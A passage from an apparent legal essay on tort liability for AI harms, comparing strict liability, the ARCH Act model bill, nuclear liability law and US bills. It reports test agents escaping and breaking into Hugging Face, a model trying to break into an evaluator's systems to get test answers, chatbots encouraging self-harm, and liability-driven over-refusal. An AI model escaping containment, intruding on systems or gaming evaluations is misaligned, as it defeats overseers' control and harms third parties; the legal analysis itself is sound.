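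Posner's approach makes strict liability harder to establish for the victims of the July escape. The warnings that OpenAI missed would help them prove negligence, but the same warnings suggest that a more careful company would have prevented the escape, in which case Posner would see no need for strict liability. The victims would have to show that such tests are dangerous even when run carefully. The similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta are some evidence that the industry's usual precautions are not enough, though all three companies may have been careless. OpenAI could answer that a developer can move its activity more easily than a railway can, by running the test on machines with no outside connection. That answer might defeat strict liability, but it would come close to admitting negligence.

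The Washington tanker case gives victims a better argument. After an AI accident, the logs usually survive and record what the agent did, but not why its training led it to do that, so an expert may be unable to say which precaution would have made a difference.

Sykes, a law professor at Stanford, agrees with the result in *Indiana Harbor* but finds the Restatement's factors hard to justify economically and thinks Posner followed them too faithfully. He would have preferred to dismiss the claim on the ground that the yard company was in the business of moving hazardous chemicals, belonged to the same chain of contracts, and had accepted the risk. A business that buys access to a model and suffers from its mistakes is in a similar position. This objection would not apply to Hugging Face, which had no say in OpenAI's test.

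### The argument for frontier AI

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues for strict liability for advanced AI. Under the Third Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it is not in common usage and poses a highly significant risk despite reasonable care. Weil thinks that training and deploying frontier models clearly meets the first condition, because it takes so much computing power that few companies can do it, at least with current technology. The second condition is disputed. Weil believes it is met too, because careful developers may still be unable to prevent a catastrophe in which a model escapes control or a criminal misuses it.

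In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil explains why he thinks negligence is a poor substitute for strict liability. The victim has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken and that would have prevented the injury, which is hard when nobody knows how to make the system safe. Courts also look narrowly at the defendant's conduct. If a driver hits a pedestrian, they ask whether he was speeding or texting, not whether he needed to drive such a heavy car or make the trip at all. They would be just as unlikely to ask whether a company should have built a certain kind of model.

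Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of a developer that does all the standard training and testing before releasing a model. Someone then bypasses the safeguards and uses the model to run a huge internet scam. Weil thinks the developer would probably not be negligent, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. This goes too far, since a court might well find it careless to release a model with safeguards known to be weak. The example works better if the engineers had good reason to trust the safeguards.

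Weil describes his proposal as consistent with the reasons for the doctrine, but concedes that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be a "substantial doctrinal innovation". A judge who applied the present rules mechanically would probably not reach that result. Weil told AXRP in April 2024 that courts had the power to take this step but would first have to be persuaded of a view of AI risk they did not yet hold. A claimant could now offer the July escape as evidence, but the agents did little lasting damage, and a judge might take that as a sign that the risk is not so high.

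Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, relies on developers' own statements that models are rapidly getting better at breaking into computers and that safeguards are bound to be imperfect. He also cites an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, where a model under evaluation tried to break into the institute's own systems to find the answers to an impossible task. He concludes that advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. That is not enough under the Restatements, since driving also leaves a risk that nobody can fully remove. A claimant would have to show that the remaining risk from AI is highly significant.

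Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, applies the six factors to a widely used program that selects patients for extra care. The program favoured White patients over Black ones, and Henson argues that its use could count as abnormally dangerous. She compares AI with nuclear power in its early years because the creators of both admitted they did not fully understand the harm their technology might do. She would apply strict liability only to injuries to people, land or personal property, and only when using the particular AI tool could be called abnormally dangerous.

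Her example poses a difficulty for her own argument, because a hospital that compared the program's choices with the patients' actual health would have had a good chance of discovering the bias. Posner would therefore probably have treated the case as one of negligence. The comparison with nuclear power suits frontier models better than it does a program for ranking patients.

Henson also proposes dropping common usage and the appropriateness of the place from the six factors when the activity involves AI. Dropping the place factor makes sense, because a model on a server in Oregon can do harm in Lyon as easily as next door. Dropping common usage would have much larger effects. That factor excludes driving from the doctrine, and without it a court would have to decide which of the thousands of everyday programs that use AI count as abnormally dangerous.

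### Strict liability for dangerous capabilities only

A narrower rule would apply only to harm from capabilities that make it abnormally dangerous to release the model at all. Ramakrishnan, who opposes the idea, says it would cover the ability to design or synthesise new pathogens without human help, but not the ability to send e-mails very efficiently, even though that ability is useful to someone who spreads malicious software.

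This version avoids the main problem of deciding whether a general-purpose model is dangerous as a whole. The developer will be strictly liable if someone uses the model to make a new virus, however harmless its other uses. A developer that has tested for dangerous capabilities also knows before release which ones to worry about. This version resembles the rule that a defendant is liable only for the harm that makes an activity abnormally dangerous, but it defines the activity by what the model can do.

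In the test-escape case, the companies could argue that the agents got in by using exactly the ability that OpenAI was measuring. The misuse case would depend on what the criminal asked for. The harm came from a dangerous capability if the model planned and carried out the attack, but not if it only corrected the grammar of a fraudulent e-mail to the hospital's staff. The modified-model and chatbot cases would stay under other rules, because reading test results and holding a conversation are useful abilities that sometimes go wrong. Ramakrishnan is right that most injuries from AI would remain outside the rule.

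Strict liability can also be limited to very large accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) mentions a preference for making developers strictly and solely liable, up to a cap, for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. Under this regime, a hospital attacked with the help of a model might recover only if the attack was part of a much larger event.

### Sellers and users of dangerous things

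Ramakrishnan's first doctrinal objection is that courts have generally refused to hold sellers and distributors of dangerous items, as opposed to their users, strictly liable under this doctrine. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), the Oregon Supreme Court required the danger to be inherent in the activity, not the result of improper use. A comment in the Third Restatement applies the same reasoning to gun sales, because the danger comes from misuse of the gun rather than from the sale. In 2013, North Carolina's highest court held that possessing a lawful but dangerous object does not make someone automatically liable when a third party uses it to commit a crime.

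The objection is strong where the developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer then cannot stop users from misusing the model, just as a gun maker cannot stop buyers from misusing its guns. The Third Restatement's test strengthens the objection because it considers only the risk that remains when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and a criminal who attacks a hospital is not taking reasonable care.

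The comparison with a gun maker is less exact for a hosted model, because the developer keeps the model and its own machines carry out every step of the attack that the criminal requests. No one would call a gun maker a mere seller if it fired the gun on its customers' instructions. But the developer still has a good argument from *Burkett*, because the criminal chose the target and the service would have harmed nobody without him.

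The objection has no force in the test-escape case. OpenAI sold nothing and was the only user, so the rule that protects makers and sellers does not apply to it. Like the quarry company or the balloonist, OpenAI itself carried out the activity that caused the harm.

Weil answers the comparison with guns by arguing that nobody can make a gun that works for defending a home but not for murder, whereas AI developers are already building safeguards that allow good uses of a model and block bad ones. This is a reason to hold developers liable, since they can do something about misuse after the sale. But it supports strict liability less well, because the better the safeguards work, the easier it is for a court to say that reasonable care can deal with the risk and that negligence is enough. Weil's position is consistent only if safeguards can reduce misuse but even the best of them leave a serious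 risk, which is what he believes.

Weil also separates developing a model from using it. In the AXRP interview, the host asked about a model that one company trains, another retrains for a particular task and a third sells to the public. Weil replied that a court would have to decide which company carried out an abnormally dangerous activity, and at which step. Strict liability would apply to each company whose step qualified, and negligence to the others. Weil said that liability would be joint and several in most states, but that some allow a victim to recover from each company only its share.

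This approach addresses the seller's exemption simply, by treating training and releasing the model as the developer's own dangerous activity, regardless of what the buyer does later. But *Burkett* suggests that courts may treat the release of a model as only a sale. In the modified-model case, the distinction would help the developer. Even if training the original model was abnormally dangerous, a missed diagnosis is not the kind of harm that made it so, and the patient would have to prove that the clinic or the developer was negligent.

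### Common usage and the spread of capabilities

Ramakrishnan also objects that dangerous capabilities are likely to spread as more developers, including some outside the United States, learn to build comparable models. He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said in April 2026 that the company's newest model, which had powerful hacking skills, was not special. Clark expected other companies to have equally capable models soon, and Chinese open-weight models to follow within a year and a half. If Clark is right, developing such a model may come to look like common usage, and under the Third Restatement it would no longer be abnormally dangerous, whatever the risk.

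Weil concedes part of the objection with the phrase "at least with current technology". But the objection conflates running a published model, which may soon be common, with training a new one, which may stay rare for much longer. The trial judge in *Indiana Harbor* took the common-usage factor to depend on the number of participants. Posner explained the factor differently, reasoning that a very common activity is unlikely to be seen as highly dangerous or to lack a known way of making it safe. If hacking tools spread faster than defences against them, running a dangerous model will be common without being safe, and Posner's reason for the exception will no longer apply. A judge bound by the wording of the Third Restatement would have to apply the exception anyway, but under the Second she could give common usage less weight.

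Ramakrishnan's remaining doctrinal objection is that abnormally dangerous abilities have no clear boundary. If the ability to conduct a long cyberattack on a power grid without human help is abnormally dangerous, he asks whether the same is true of the ability to find weaknesses in sophisticated code, and then in simple code. These abilities differ in how much harm a court should expect from them, but nothing about them marks the point at which one becomes abnormally dangerous. He thinks negligence deals with such differences more openly by demanding more care, and a better justification, as the risk rises.

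That criticism is fair for any rule that names capabilities, but it applies almost as well to the existing doctrine. Factors (a) and (b) are also matters of degree, and judges have had to distinguish fireworks from high explosives. Even a boundary whose exact place is arbitrary has some value, because once a court rules that a capability is abnormally dangerous, other developers know the rule before they release their models. They learn much less from a jury's finding that one company was careless. Ramakrishnan notes that statutes in California and New York already require frontier developers to disclose their precautions against the misuse of dangerous capabilities, so legislators at least think they can describe those capabilities. Borderline cases would still be hard, and experts on each side would argue over what a model could do.

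He adds that even where the boundary is clear, strict liability would be a poor rule if releasing a dangerous model helps defenders more than attackers. This argument depends on benefits the developer cannot charge for.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, a reply to an earlier article by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, Weil (2024) argues that strict liability is easier for courts to apply because they do not have to decide what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field. This is true once a court has classified the activity as abnormally dangerous, and it would spare a jury much of the evidence about OpenAI's test environment. But to classify the activity, the judge has to decide whether careful developers can avoid the danger, which raises the question of reasonable care again. Later claimants benefit most because they can rely on the first ruling.

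### Physical harm and stolen data

The doctrine's traditional limit to physical harm, which Porcaro acknowledges, may matter more in practice than any of Ramakrishnan's objections. The Second Restatement refers to harm to people, land and chattels, and the Third to physical harm. If an agent destroyed a server, the owner could point to a damaged chattel. When an agent copies private files and leaves the server working, as happened at Hugging Face, the physical harm is much less obvious.

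The yard company in *Indiana Harbor* also claimed its clean-up costs. Hugging Face could argue that what it spent investigating and repairing the break-in is the digital equivalent. But the costs in *Indiana Harbor* arose from chemical contamination of land and water, which weakens the comparison. A court that accepted Hugging Face's argument would be extending the doctrine both to software and to purely digital clean-up.

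In the misuse case, the limit could divide the victims of a single attack. The patient whose treatment was delayed suffered bodily injury, which is the kind of harm that made the activity dangerous if that activity was offering a model able to disable critical infrastructure. The hospital's bill for restoring its records is a financial loss with no injury to its property, so the same judge might require the hospital to prove negligence. A pathogen designed with a model's help would not raise this problem. The legal case for the narrow rule for dangerous capabilities is therefore strongest for biological weapons and weaker for the cyberattacks that have actually happened.

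### Claims in the courts

No court appears to have decided whether training, releasing or running an AI model is an abnormally dangerous activity. Porcaro, writing on 29 July 2026, thought someone would eventually make the argument, perhaps after a data breach or a scam that relied on a hosted model. The early suits that Ramakrishnan lists include *Raine v. OpenAI* and *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court in Florida ruled on motions to dismiss in 2025. Both arose from the suicides of teenagers who had used chatbots. Claimants in such cases have little reason to rely on this doctrine, since using a chatbot is common and they can sue for negligence or a defective product.

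The facts of the nonprofit's September suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach are better suited to strict liability, but the main reported allegation is fault. If a claimant sought strict liability, courts in different states could rule differently, and the limit to physical harm would be an obstacle in any state that follows either Restatement.

Weil would rather not wait for judges to establish liability, because he wants developers to expect it before they make their decisions, and a series of court cases may take too long to create that expectation. He writes that his case for liability is not a case for judge-made law. A state legislature could name the activity, include data loss and disregard both *Burkett* and the common-usage rule. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has already published a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable by statute.

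## Making frontier developers strictly liable by statute

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. The bill would let state legislatures classify frontier AI as abnormally dangerous without waiting for a judge to do so.

A state that adopted the bill would declare the development, training and release of frontier models to be an abnormally dangerous activity. Judges would no longer have to apply the Restatement tests, so it would not matter how common the activity had become or whether a more careful company could have avoided the accident. The victim would have to prove that a frontier model caused catastrophic harm and that the defendant was one of the model's developers. The developer could not argue in its defence that the model had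 acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. The bill lists no defences, not even the force majeure defence that Russian law allows.

The declaration may reach further than the Future of Life Institute intends. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute's short explanation of the bill, treats frontier development as ultrahazardous only when it causes catastrophic harm. The declaration contains no such limit, and it refers to the state's common law. Since the bill also preserves every other claim, someone with a smaller loss could rely on the declaration in an ordinary common-law claim. A legislature that wanted strict liability only for catastrophes would need to write that limit into the declaration.

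### Which companies and which models

Under the bill, a company is a frontier developer if it has carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and develops or controls a frontier model. The bill puts the number in square brackets, so each state can choose its own. A frontier model is one that can work in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and can cause catastrophic harm. The definition excludes programs built for a single task.

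This definition avoids most of Ramakrishnan's objection that dangerous capabilities have no clear boundary, because by the time of the lawsuit the model has caused a catastrophe and was evidently capable of it. Developers benefit less, because before the accident they may not know which of their models are covered.

The computing threshold gives some warning, but it applies to the company, not to each model. Once a company has completed one training run of that size, its smaller general-purpose models are covered too if they are dangerous enough. A rival that reached the same capabilities with less computing power would be exempt, as would a small firm that downloaded a frontier model and trained away its safeguards. Computing power is a better measure of a developer's spending than of danger, and it will become a worse measure of danger as training becomes more efficient.

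### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The deaths and injuries may come from one event or add up over twelve months across all of one developer's models.

OpenAI's test escape in July would not have qualified under the bill. The agents killed nobody and, as far as anyone has reported, did far less than $1 billion in damage, and a site that hosts AI models is probably not critical infrastructure. A much more destructive escape would be covered even if the developer had never released the model. It is less clear whether stolen or corrupted data would count towards the $1 billion, because the bill refers only to "damage to property". The answer would matter for most cyberattacks, and a legislature could easily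 settle it.

In the misuse case, whether the hospital must prove fault depends on how important it is. The bill borrows a federal definition of critical infrastructure, which covers systems so vital that losing them would seriously weaken the country's security, economy or public health. It also adds assets of similar importance to the state. One ordinary hospital would probably not qualify, so it would have to prove negligence. If the same criminal disabled hospitals across the state, all of them could probably sue without proving fault.

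The twelve-month rule could also cover the chatbot case. A single suicide is far below the threshold, but a parent could sue under the bill if one developer's models had caused 100 deaths within a year. She would also have to prove that the models caused the other 99 deaths, using conversations she has never seen. A class action, which the bill allows, would be more practical.

### Who would have to pay

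The bill makes all frontier developers in the "chain of development" jointly and severally liable. The chain includes whoever trained the original model, substantially retrained it or published its weights, but excludes anyone whose contribution was too remote to be a legal cause of the harm. A developer that pays can recover from the others in proportion to their contributions.

Developers that publish their model's weights are liable for catastrophic harm from any use of the model, or of a model derived from it, during the five years after release, but only if the harm was reasonably foreseeable. Developers that host their models are liable for all catastrophic harm, foreseeable or not. The only time limit is that victims must sue within six years of discovering the injury. The difference is understandable, since a developer cannot withdraw published weights after learning of a danger.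 But the rule is also lighter for the form of release that the developer controls less, much as it is under Article 1079 of the Russian code.

The ARCH Act exempts deployers, distributors, cloud providers, users and universities from the liability it creates, unless they belong to the same group of companies as the developer. A victim can still sue a careless deployer for negligence. In the modified-model case, the patient's claim against the clinic would not change. If a flaw in the original weights led clinics everywhere to miss the same disease, and more than 500 people became seriously ill within a year, the patients might also be able to sue the developer without proving fault.

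The institute complains that developers use their contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses that have little ability to test or repair the model. The bill therefore voids any contract term that requires anyone other than a frontier developer to indemnify one for liability under the Act. Read literally, this would also void the developer's own liability insurance, because an insurer agrees to indemnify the insured. That cannot be what the institute wants. The bill does not require developers to insure, but it needs an express exception for those who choose to.

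### The nuclear model

In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, a special liability statute for nuclear power, because private companies were unwilling to build reactors while a single accident could bankrupt them. Today the operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all such reactors contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total, and Congress has promised to consider what else to do for the victims if the damage exceeds it. After an accident that the regulator declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the operator gives up the defence that it took reasonable care.

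The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 make the operator of a nuclear plant strictly and exclusively liable, so victims cannot sue the company that built the reactor or supplied the fuel. The operator must carry insurance, a country may cap the operator's liability, and claims normally go to the courts of the country where the accident happened. The result is similar under American law, where victims may in theory sue the builder but the operator's cover pays. Germany and Japan make the operator exclusively liable without a cap.

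*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar regime for AI. Developers of frontier models would be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap, for "critical AI occurrences", which are events that cause catastrophic losses or could easily have done so. A statute might define these events by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the type of threat (a biological weapon, for instance) or the target. Developers could still raise a defence against a victim who had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it.

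Trout presents this as a copy of the nuclear precedent, but nuclear law places liability on the company that runs the reactor and protects the company that designed it. Applied literally to AI, that rule would make whoever runs the model liable. This would be the developer for a hosted model but the clinic in the modified-model case, where the company that trained the original model would not be liable. Trout chooses the developer because earlier research generally found that developers can prevent harm most cheaply, particularly where models are autonomous and deployers know little about them. That is a good reason, but it comes from the economics of AI rather than from nuclear law.

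| | ARCH Act | Price-Anderson Act | Nuclear conventions | Trout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Every frontier developer in the chain | The operator, then all reactor operators | The operator alone | The developer alone |
| Cap | None | About $16 billion | Optional, above a minimum | Well above what the developer could pay |
| Insurance | Not compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
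| When strict liability applies | After a catastrophe | After an extraordinary nuclear occurrence | After any nuclear accident that causes damage | After a catastrophe or a near miss |

### Whether to cap liability

Trout argues that every company's liability is already limited to what it can pay before it goes bankrupt. This is a reply to the objection that a cap favors the industry by making others bear every loss above it. Suppose an accident does $300 billion of damage and the developer has $60 billion in assets. Under the ARCH Act, the victims would be entitled to the full $300 billion but could collect at most $60 billion, and might have to share that with other creditors. If the law capped liability at $200 billion and the developer had insurance for that amount, they would collect $200 billion, but a cap of $20 billion would leave them worse off than no cap.

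The scheme therefore depends on whether anyone will sell that much insurance. After almost seventy years, the American nuclear industry's arrangements provide less than a tenth of $200 billion, most of it from the operators. Trout expects insurers to offer affordable cover only if there is a cap, and would leave uninsurable risks to the government.

He adds that a cap far above about $200 billion would probably only make developers do less, without making them more careful. He sees this as a reason for a cap because AI may bring large benefits that its developers cannot charge for. Someone who thinks frontier development is moving too fast could use the same prediction to argue against a cap.

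### One defendant or several

Exclusive liability makes it clear to victims whom to sue and lowers the industry's insurance costs, since only one company has to insure against each accident. Under the ARCH Act, as under the CIS Model Law, several companies may need cover for the same accident. The two approaches differ little when a hosted model has only one developer, but they differ a lot when one company publishes weights, a second retrains them at great expense and the resulting model causes a catastrophe. Trout's proposal would need a rule for deciding which company is liable, and the short paper does not provide one.

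If only developers could be liable, deployers would have less reason to be careful, for example before giving an agent control of a water system. The ARCH Act avoids this problem by preserving negligence claims against deployers. The nuclear conventions let an operator recover from a supplier if their contract expressly provides for it, whereas the ARCH Act forbids developers to recover from their customers by contract.

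### A threshold or all harm

The catastrophe threshold keeps everyday disputes about chatbots and medical software out of the strict liability regime, which makes the bill easier to defend to legislators. A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would cover many of those disputes by treating frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, except where a third party has substantially altered the model.

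But any threshold treats nearly identical cases differently. If a model killed 99 people, their families would have to prove negligence or a defect, and a hundredth death would relieve all of them of that burden. Because deaths are counted across all of a developer's models, a company with many users would also reach the threshold sooner than a small competitor whose models are just as dangerous per use.

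Extending strict liability to near misses, as Trout proposes, would partly solve this. If the July escape could easily have been catastrophic, Hugging Face could recover its actual losses, however modest, without proving fault. But it is hard to decide what could easily have happened. Under the Price-Anderson Act the nuclear regulator decides whether an accident was extraordinary, and AI has no regulator with the same experience. The Institute for Law & AI would instead base strict liability on the type of harm. It has advised Congress to hold developers and some deployers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical and similar weapons. This test is easier to apply because nobody has to count victims, and an attack on one hospital might be enough to trigger liability.

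### Bills in Congress

On 30 September 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the subcommittee's chairman, Republican Josh Hawley, summed up his view as "if you break it, you pay for it". Hawley's own bill requires fault, even though that phrase sounds like strict liability. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes the bill as making companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

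Hawley is sponsoring the bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, with the Democrat Chris Murphy. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced it. The bill would amend the federal law against computer hacking and carry both civil and criminal liability. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. This standard is closer to negligence than to recklessness. OpenAI could hardly deny such knowledge about models whose hacking skills it was measuring, so a case about the July escape would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. In the misuse case, industry-standard safeguards might well be enough to avoid liability.

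Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, asked the senators to go further. He said hacking laws often require proof of intent, which prosecutors may be unable to find when an agent acts without human direction. *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) reports that Ohm recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious physical injury or death. Under that rule, the patient in the misuse case would not have to prove fault, but the hospital would still have to prove it to recover the cost of restoring its records. Most of the subcommittee's other Republicans showed little enthusiasm for new rules, and Roll Call quotes two of them on the need to keep up with China.

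Other federal proposals rely on product liability or negligence. Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin announced the AI LEAD Act a year before the hearing. It would classify AI systems as products, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). Developers would face claims including defective design and failure to warn. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary defines a developer to include anyone who substantially modifies a system, so the clinic in the modified-model case could be a developer as well. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a deployer could ask the court to dismiss a claim against it if the developer was available and solvent. This mild form of channelling protects victims better than full exclusivity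 because the deployer stays in the case when the developer cannot pay.

The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). In October, House Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

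Congress could also stop the states from acting. Roll Call (2026) reported in June on a bipartisan draft, supported by Trahan, that would override state AI laws for three years. If such an override extended to liability, a state's ARCH Act would have no effect until the override expired.

### The Illinois shield

Illinois has considered almost the reverse of the ARCH Act. Senate Bill 3444 would protect frontier developers from liability for the largest accidents. PPC Land reports that Democratic state senator Bill Cunningham introduced it on 4 February 2026. It too uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, or alternatively $100 million in computing costs, according to The New American's *OpenAI Backs Bill Shielding AI Firms From Liability in Mass-harm Scenarios*. The protection covers the death or serious injury of 100 or more people and property damage above $1 billion, including harm from weapons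 of mass destruction (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). To qualify, a developer must have published a safety plan and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

A developer whose carelessness killed 99 people could therefore be liable in negligence, but one whose carelessness killed 100 could not. That cutoff is hard to justify, even for someone who thinks the industry needs protection from ruinous claims. The Price-Anderson Act also protects the nuclear industry, but in return it guarantees victims a large sum. The Illinois bill would give them a safety plan that, as Munis notes, nobody has the power to enforce.

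OpenAI supported the bill, arguing that its approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it and supported Senate Bill 3261, which would require developers to report catastrophic risks and make them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress, including through self-harm. Senate Bill 3261 would help the parent in the chatbot case if the user was a child. Experts told Munis in April that the shield bill was unlikely to pass. Weil, who called the shield bill's approach "pretty indefensible", has worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would increase developers' liability.

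### Open weights and customers' markets

By October, strict liability had gained enough support that Kahn (2026) set out its drawbacks in *Strict liability is gaining traction*. Kahn warns that it might not work, partly because a developer may be unable to pay for the damage from a catastrophe. It could also hold back open-source development and might push AI companies into their customers' markets.

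The concern about open-source models is serious. A company that gives its weights away cannot see what people do with them, and most of those people pay it nothing that could cover the risk. Under the ARCH Act, it might stop publishing its most capable models. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, which they say strengthen defences and increase transparency. Those benefits would also be lost if developers stopped publishing the models because of liability.

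Supporters of the bill can reply that it covers only foreseeable catastrophes within five years and exempts universities and anyone below the computing threshold, so most open development would continue. Atkinson (2025) argues in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* that open-source AI is not ethical or lawful merely because it is open, and that companies use talk of "democratization" to win exemptions. If a company would publish a model only if strangers bear the losses from a catastrophe, discouraging publication may be the right result. This argument is convincing for a model that makes it much easier to build a biological weapon, but less so for one whose hacking skills help defenders at least as much as attackers. It also does not address foreign developers. An Illinois court could order a Chinese company to pay, but might find no assets to seize, and American users could keep downloading the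 company's models.

The concern that developers will take over their customers' businesses follows from the ARCH Act's exemptions. If a developer must pay for a catastrophe caused through a hospital group's scheduling service or a bank's trading agent, and cannot make the customer reimburse it, it may prefer to run the service itself. It would then control how the model behaves and keep the whole profit, while the independent deployers that the bill is meant to protect would lose their business. But the bill still lets developers manage the risk by charging more for dangerous uses, requiring safeguards or refusing customers. Very few scheduling services could cause 100 deaths, so the pressure to take over should be strongest in areas such as power grids and laboratories, where closer control by the developer might be an advantage.

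Some opponents of regulation now support liability as a substitute for it. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, agrees with Hawley that companies should pay for the damage they cause but denies that this makes regulation unnecessary. The ARCH Act is compatible with his view because it expressly preserves the powers of state agencies.

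## The case for fault and product liability instead

Each strict rule described so far has to define what it covers, whether that is dangerous activities, things in someone's custody or frontier models. Negligence applies to almost anything a person does that might physically injure someone else. Ramakrishnan thinks this breadth suits a technology whose uses nobody can list. He also proposes two changes to negligence law that would bring it closer to liability without fault.

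### Benefits the developer cannot charge for

His main argument is that a general rule of strict liability would give developers reason to offer less than the public would want, because they would pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into other people's databases and empties a cryptocurrency wallet. The developer would have to pay for the theft, but would receive only part of the value that other beginners create when they use the same lessons to write useful software.

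This would affect individual answers as well as decisions about releasing a model. If users ask what dose of a common medicine is safe, the developer has to decide how readily the model should reply. If the developer were strictly liable whenever a user misused the answer to harm himself, it would have a reason to make the model refuse too often. Under negligence, the developer pays only if giving the answer was unjustified, so its interest is closer to the public's. But courts make mistakes, so negligence could have a similar effect, and Ramakrishnan accepts that judges may have to dismiss weak claims early to prevent this.

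Weil answers that governments should subsidise useful AI development and leave strict liability in place. Ramakrishnan replies that even a heavily subsidised developer would still have reason to block a question that might lead to a lawsuit. Only a payment tied to particular kinds of answer would remove that reason, and no government is likely to run such a scheme soon. His reply is persuasive for everyday answers about medicine or code. It is less persuasive for a test like OpenAI's, because although the public benefits from knowing how well models can attack computers, it would get most of that benefit from a test on machines with no route to the internet.

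The argument also resolves the modified-model case. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that obtains a model's weights and carelessly retrains them to diagnose rare diseases. He would hold the university liable, but the developer only if it had some reason to expect carelessness. On this view, the fact that the clinic started from a developer's model does not by itself give the clinic's patient a claim against that developer.

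Kim (2023) adds that calling AI autonomous hides human choices. Negligence trials are largely about such choices, including which safeguards to switch off and when to release a model. Judges can assess these choices without explaining how the model produced a particular sentence, just as they can decide whether an employer trained a driver properly without understanding the driver's brain. California already bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence. But supporters of strict liability can accept Kim's point too, since the ARCH Act would also reject that defence. The point is a stronger objection to the Russian test of incomplete human control, because a claimant who relies on that test has to emphasise the agents' actions rather than people's decisions.

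### A duty of care for money and distress

American negligence law rarely covers purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a famous stock trader's parrot, which escapes and makes intelligent-sounding remarks about the market. A stranger buys shares because of the remarks and loses money. The trader owes her nothing, even if he was careless and could have foreseen the loss. The law would treat a developer the same way if its AI sales agent defrauded a customer. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to hold careless accountants liable in negligence to a lender who had relied on their inaccurate audit, because they had no special relationship with the lender.

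Ramakrishnan's first reform would fill this gap by requiring developers to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort, such as fraud, if a human did it. It would not create a general duty to prevent distress or financial loss, under which users could sue a company for retiring a model they had become attached to. He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let outsiders sue an investment bank for carelessly supervising an employee who had defrauded them. He argues that a developer is even more closely connected with its agent's fraud because it made the agent.

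Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that repeatedly gets into a company's database and damages nothing, but the company spends heavily to understand the threat. He thinks the company currently has no claim in tort, and that a court would have to borrow from the federal hacking statute to create one. Hugging Face was in a similar position in the test-escape case, although the agents also downloaded private code. It might therefore gain more from a wider duty of care than from a strict liability rule limited to physical harm.

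The drawback is that courts would have to establish the duty separately for each kind of wrong. Until they do so for fraud, a customer defrauded by an AI agent may have little or no claim against the developer.

### How the malfunction rule works

The other reform concerns proof. An American claimant must first produce enough evidence of carelessness for the judge to let the jury decide, and then persuade the jury that the defendant was more likely careless than not. Sometimes the accident itself is enough evidence to reach the jury. If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the jury may infer that someone was careless. Many states have a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction, and Ramakrishnan would extend the idea to the behaviour of AI models.

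In the chatbot case, his rule would work as follows:

1. The parent produces the conversations in which the chatbot encouraged her child to self-harm.
2. The judge decides whether this was a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests several possible tests: whether the behaviour would be a crime or intentional tort if a human did it, whether it violates a clear expectation of safety, and whether it departs from what the developer intended or should have intended.
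3. If it was a malfunction, the judge must let the jury decide whether the developer was careless, even if the parent has no expert witness and no internal documents.
4. The developer can respond with evidence of its testing and safeguards.
5. The jury may infer carelessness from the conversations, but does not have to. If it finds care and carelessness equally likely, the parent loses.

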